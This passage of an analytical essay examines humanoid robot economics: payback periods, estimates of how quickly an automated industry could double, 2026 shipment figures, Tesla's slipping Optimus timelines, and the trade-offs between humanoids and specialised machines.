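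Repairs add $1.50 per running hour, or about $6,600 a year, and one supervisor paid $30 an hour for every ten robots adds another $3 an hour per robot. After these costs, the robot saves its owner only $3 an hour and takes 10,000 hours, or 2.3 years, to pay for itself. The table also shows a $100,000 robot with the same running costs.

| Case | Net saving per hour | Hours a week | Payback, $30,000 robot | Payback, $100,000 robot |
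|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's example | $30 | 168 | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Four times slower | $7.50 | 168 | 24 weeks | 79 weeks |
| Half the running time | $30 | 84 | 12 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Slower, half the time | $7.50 | 84 | 48 weeks | 159 weeks |
| The same, with repairs and supervision | $3 | 84 | 119 weeks | 397 weeks |

Supervision costs can make the investment unprofitable. If one person could supervise only four of the slow robots, supervision would cost $7.50 an hour for each robot, which is all its labour is worth. The robot would then never make a profit, even if it were free.

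A robot also has to last long enough to recover its cost. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to make sure the company's Optimus humanoid doesn't wear out after a month of use. In Binder's example, a robot that wore out after a month of round-the-clock work (720 hours) would save its owner $21,600, for a net loss of $8,400.

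By these calculations, robots save money faster in factories and warehouses that run at night than in homes. A robot that replaced one hour of paid housework a day would take 1,000 days to save $30,000, however fast it worked.

If a robot paid for itself in six weeks, its price would probably rise above $30,000. Buyers could pay ten times as much and still recover their money in just over a year. Binder expects investors to outbid other customers for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. The limit would then be how fast industry could build more robots and the factories and power plants they require.

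### How fast automated industry could double

Davidson and Hadshar tried to estimate this in two ways, assuming present-day machines and plenty of cheap AI to run them.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing produced value equal to about 48% of its physical capital (buildings and machines). At that rate, it would need about two years to produce as much capital as it already had. If each new machine started work immediately, growth would compound and the doubling would take only 1.4 years, but a complex factory often takes more than a year to build. They think better management by AI could make the process two to four times faster, and conclude that a doubling would take roughly a year or less.

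Most of the reduction from two years to one therefore comes from a guess about AI management. The 48% also covers all manufacturing, including industries such as food and clothing, whose products can't be used to build more factories.

The other method starts by assuming a supply of robots, without explaining where they came from. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night would do three times as much work, and having AI direct it might double that, so its labour would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months.

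That is too short for a doubling time, because the price of one robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A company might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, it would have to build a new factory within that year, so each robot's price would have to cover about ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building quickly also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years for these reasons, then lower it to about a year because AI could replace the expensive office work that goes into making robots.

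The main text of their note suggests a doubling time of around a year, but the appendix ends with "a few years".

Binder used more detailed data, the US government's input-output tables for 2017. These record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. The mathematician John von Neumann's method gives the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. For example, if there were enough steel to double the number of factories but only enough electricity for 50% more, the economy would have to put more of its output into power plants.

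Growth is slow today, in Binder's account, because nobody can manufacture workers. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do all the work, nearly everything could go into expansion, and output would double about once a year. Other assumptions make this slower:

- With construction delays, a doubling takes longer but still well under two years.
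- If people kept half the output for themselves, a doubling would take 20 months.
- Without fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years at today's production costs.

Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computer chips would have little effect on how fast a fully automated economy grows, because they make up a small fraction of the total cost. Growth depends much more on machine tools, buildings and power, so the price of robots matters far more to their first buyers than to the growth of such an economy.

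The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. Both rely on US data about capital, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting the method they prefer. Both also assume AI can already run the machines. They start from the day capable robots arrive, so they can't help predict when that day will be.

Doubling also would not begin at full speed on that day. In Binder's simulation of the change, the whole economy's output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar note that the last doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

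Binder also considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short. This depends on workers being able to get to the tasks, so it works less well for the scattered jobs Lee worries about, such as occasional repairs at a remote mine.

### Shipped, working and productive robots

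Humanoid production is growing faster than either estimate, though from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of the year, almost four times as many as a year earlier. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* reports that Counterpoint counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, for a total above 38,000. These manufacturers can grow this fast because they buy parts and hire people from a much larger economy, whereas a fully automated industry would have to make all its own inputs.

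Counts of humanoid robot shipments are uncertain. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that 19,100 were shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) attributes that count to Smart Analytics Global and says a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000.

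A shipped robot has only left its manufacturer. A working robot does something its owner wants, such as dancing at a theme park or recording training data while a person controls it. An autonomously productive robot does useful work by itself and is worth more than it costs. The shipment counts don't show how many robots are autonomously productive.

Most humanoids shipped in the first half don't appear to have gone to factories or warehouses. Counterpoint found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for over 60% of shipments, services such as guiding visitors for 19%, manufacturing for 13%, and warehouses and logistics for 5%. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids, and some of those were in pilot projects.

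TechNode's figures seem to contradict this, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70% of shipments. But "commercial" may include robots that people hire for shows or put in shops, which Counterpoint lists separately. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of humanoid deployments.

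Some robots are closer to productive work. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, has groups of its G2 robots on production lines for electronics and car parts. Galbot's robots work in unstaffed pharmacies. To judge whether these robots are autonomously productive, a buyer would need to know how many hours they work, how often people help them and what the same job would cost without the robots.

In China, manufacturing capacity may soon exceed the demand for useful robots. On September 12, UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou where it intends to make more than 10,000 humanoid and wheeled robots a year. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) says the company plans to make about one humanoid every ten minutes. At that pace, a single eight-hour shift each day would produce 10,000 robots in about 208 working days.

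However, UBTECH had validated this pace only in a simulation and in the first days of operation. It shipped about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S series in all of 2026. Le Fil Robotique questions how quickly orders and reliable software will catch up with the factory's capacity.

The factory also shows that industry is far from having robots that reproduce themselves. UBTECH's wheeled robots unload pallets, refill bins and carry parts between workstations, and automated stations tighten more than 2,000 screws and other fasteners in each robot built. These machines do some of the work in one building, while Binder's calculation includes everything from mining onwards.

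### Tesla's changing schedule

Tesla plans to build far more robots than UBTECH but has repeatedly missed its own dates. In January 2025, Musk predicted that Tesla would make several thousand Optimus robots that year and that they would "do useful things" (Electrek, *Elon Musk says Tesla aims to build 10,000 Optimus robots this year*, 2025). His "very rough guess" was that sales to other companies would begin in the second half of 2026 (Fortune, 2025). A year later, he admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories (Electrek, 2026). By then he had also warned that early production would be "agonizingly slow" (Fortune, 2026).

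| When Tesla or Musk spoke | Claim or forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Two robots already working autonomously in a factory | In January 2026, none was doing useful work |
| June 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 robots in Tesla's factories by 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Several thousand built in 2025 and doing useful things | Missed |
| January 2025 | Sales to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 |
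| Spring 2026 | Production to start in late July or August | Tesla announced early production in October |
| October 2026 | About 20,000 robots a week after at least a year | Not yet due |

Tesla has installed most of a production line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million robots a year. But its third-quarter report gives no figures for Optimus production, orders or revenue (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). At the annual meeting on December 3, Musk said he expected Tesla to be making a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

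In January 2025, Tesla's schedule put the earliest outside sales roughly 20 months away. In October 2026, it still put them about 14 months away. If the date kept slipping at that rate, outside customers would get their first robots in late 2030. Two dates are too few for a real forecast, but they are a good reason to add time to Tesla's schedule.

Even if Tesla builds many Optimus robots, they may not be doing productive work. Tesla plans to first have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy", because it doesn't already have a fleet of robots collecting data the way its cars do. At its planned full speed, the Fremont line could make all of them in a week. But Tesla can't run the line that fast until the design is nearly finished, and it needs practising robots to help finish the AI.

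### Ten thousand parts

Binder is right that humanoids and cars use similar materials, but that doesn't mean a car company can simply buy the parts. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that Optimus has over 10,000 unique parts, none of which had been mass-produced before. Musk said production would move "as fast as the least lucky, slowest, dumbest part".

If each of 10,000 parts had a one-in-10,000 chance of arriving late or faulty in a given week, independently of the others, the chance that every part arrived on time and without faults would be 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Spare stock would prevent many of the resulting stoppages, but Tesla can't stock up on parts that it is still redesigning. Lambert reports that the hand is among the hardest parts, along with custom gears whose reliability still worries the engineers. The fingers have to be soft enough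 to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear.

Robots should gradually get cheaper as production grows. Davidson and Hadshar cite research suggesting that, across the whole economy, costs halve with about every three doublings of production. For robots, they think halving costs could take one to five doublings.

Counterpoint's figures imply that manufacturers have shipped about 54,000 humanoids since the start of 2025. Reaching 100 million would take about 11 doublings, or 11 years if the total doubles every year and 22 if it doubles every two years, close to Lee's range of 10 to 20 years. At this year's pace of quadrupling, it would take five to six years, but few industries can keep quadrupling once they become large buyers of motors and batteries. After 11 doublings, a $100,000 robot would cost about $8,000 if costs halved every three doublings, or $22,000 if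 they halved every five.

### Trials and safety approval

Customers also need time to find out whether a robot is safe and useful on their own premises. GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies, has worked with the humanoid manufacturer Apptronik since 2024. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), trials starting in 2027 will check the safety, security and technical requirements for each use, such as picking, packing and moving boxes. If the robots meet the agreed targets, the companies plan to deploy the first ones in North America in late 2027 and up to 1,000 worldwide over four years.

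That is an average of 250 a year at most, and GXO has not committed to buying a specific number. A company that expected robots to pay for themselves in six weeks would surely want them sooner. GXO will rent the robots as a service, which should reduce its losses if they wear out early, but someone still has to pay for repairs.

Safety evidence accumulates slowly when there are few robots. To be 95% confident that a robot would seriously injure someone less than once per million working hours, a regulator would need to see about three million hours of work without such an injury. A hundred robots running 84 hours a week would take almost seven years to reach that total, while 1,000 would take about eight months. Engineering tests can replace some of this experience, such as tests showing that a robot stops safely when a sensor fails. But if every major change to the AI required new trials,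 companies could not upgrade all their robots overnight in the way Isola hopes.

Binder expects regulation to delay automation but not stop it, because a state or country that banned robots would lose business to its neighbours. This argument is good for factories, which can move, but weaker for hospitals, building sites and homes, where the work has to happen near the people the rules protect.

### Humanoids or specialised machines

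Companies can use other industrial robots without waiting for humanoids. Le Fil Robotique cites International Federation of Robotics figures showing that factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.66 million in service. The 2024 installations alone are more than ten times the roughly 50,000 humanoids Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship this year. A fixed arm doesn't need to walk or balance, and is usually faster, more reliable and easier to maintain than a humanoid.

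The advantage of humanoids is that they can use the stairs, shelves and tools people already have. They make the most sense where a job is too irregular to justify rebuilding a production line. Suppose a specialised machine costs $60,000 and works at human speed, but redesigning the process around it costs another $100,000. Four humanoids at $30,000 each, working at a quarter of human speed, would do the same work for $120,000 with no redesign. The humanoids are $40,000 cheaper for one workstation, but for ten identical workstations they would cost $1.2 million, compared with $700,000 for the specialised machines and a single redesign.

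Davidson and Hadshar expect many early robots to be humanoids, because most equipment suits human workers. They expect more efficient designs to replace humanoids later. Companies that control the whole production process may skip humanoids, especially if better AI makes it cheap to set up specialised machines for small batches. The number of humanoids could therefore stay fairly low even as robots took over a large share of factory work.
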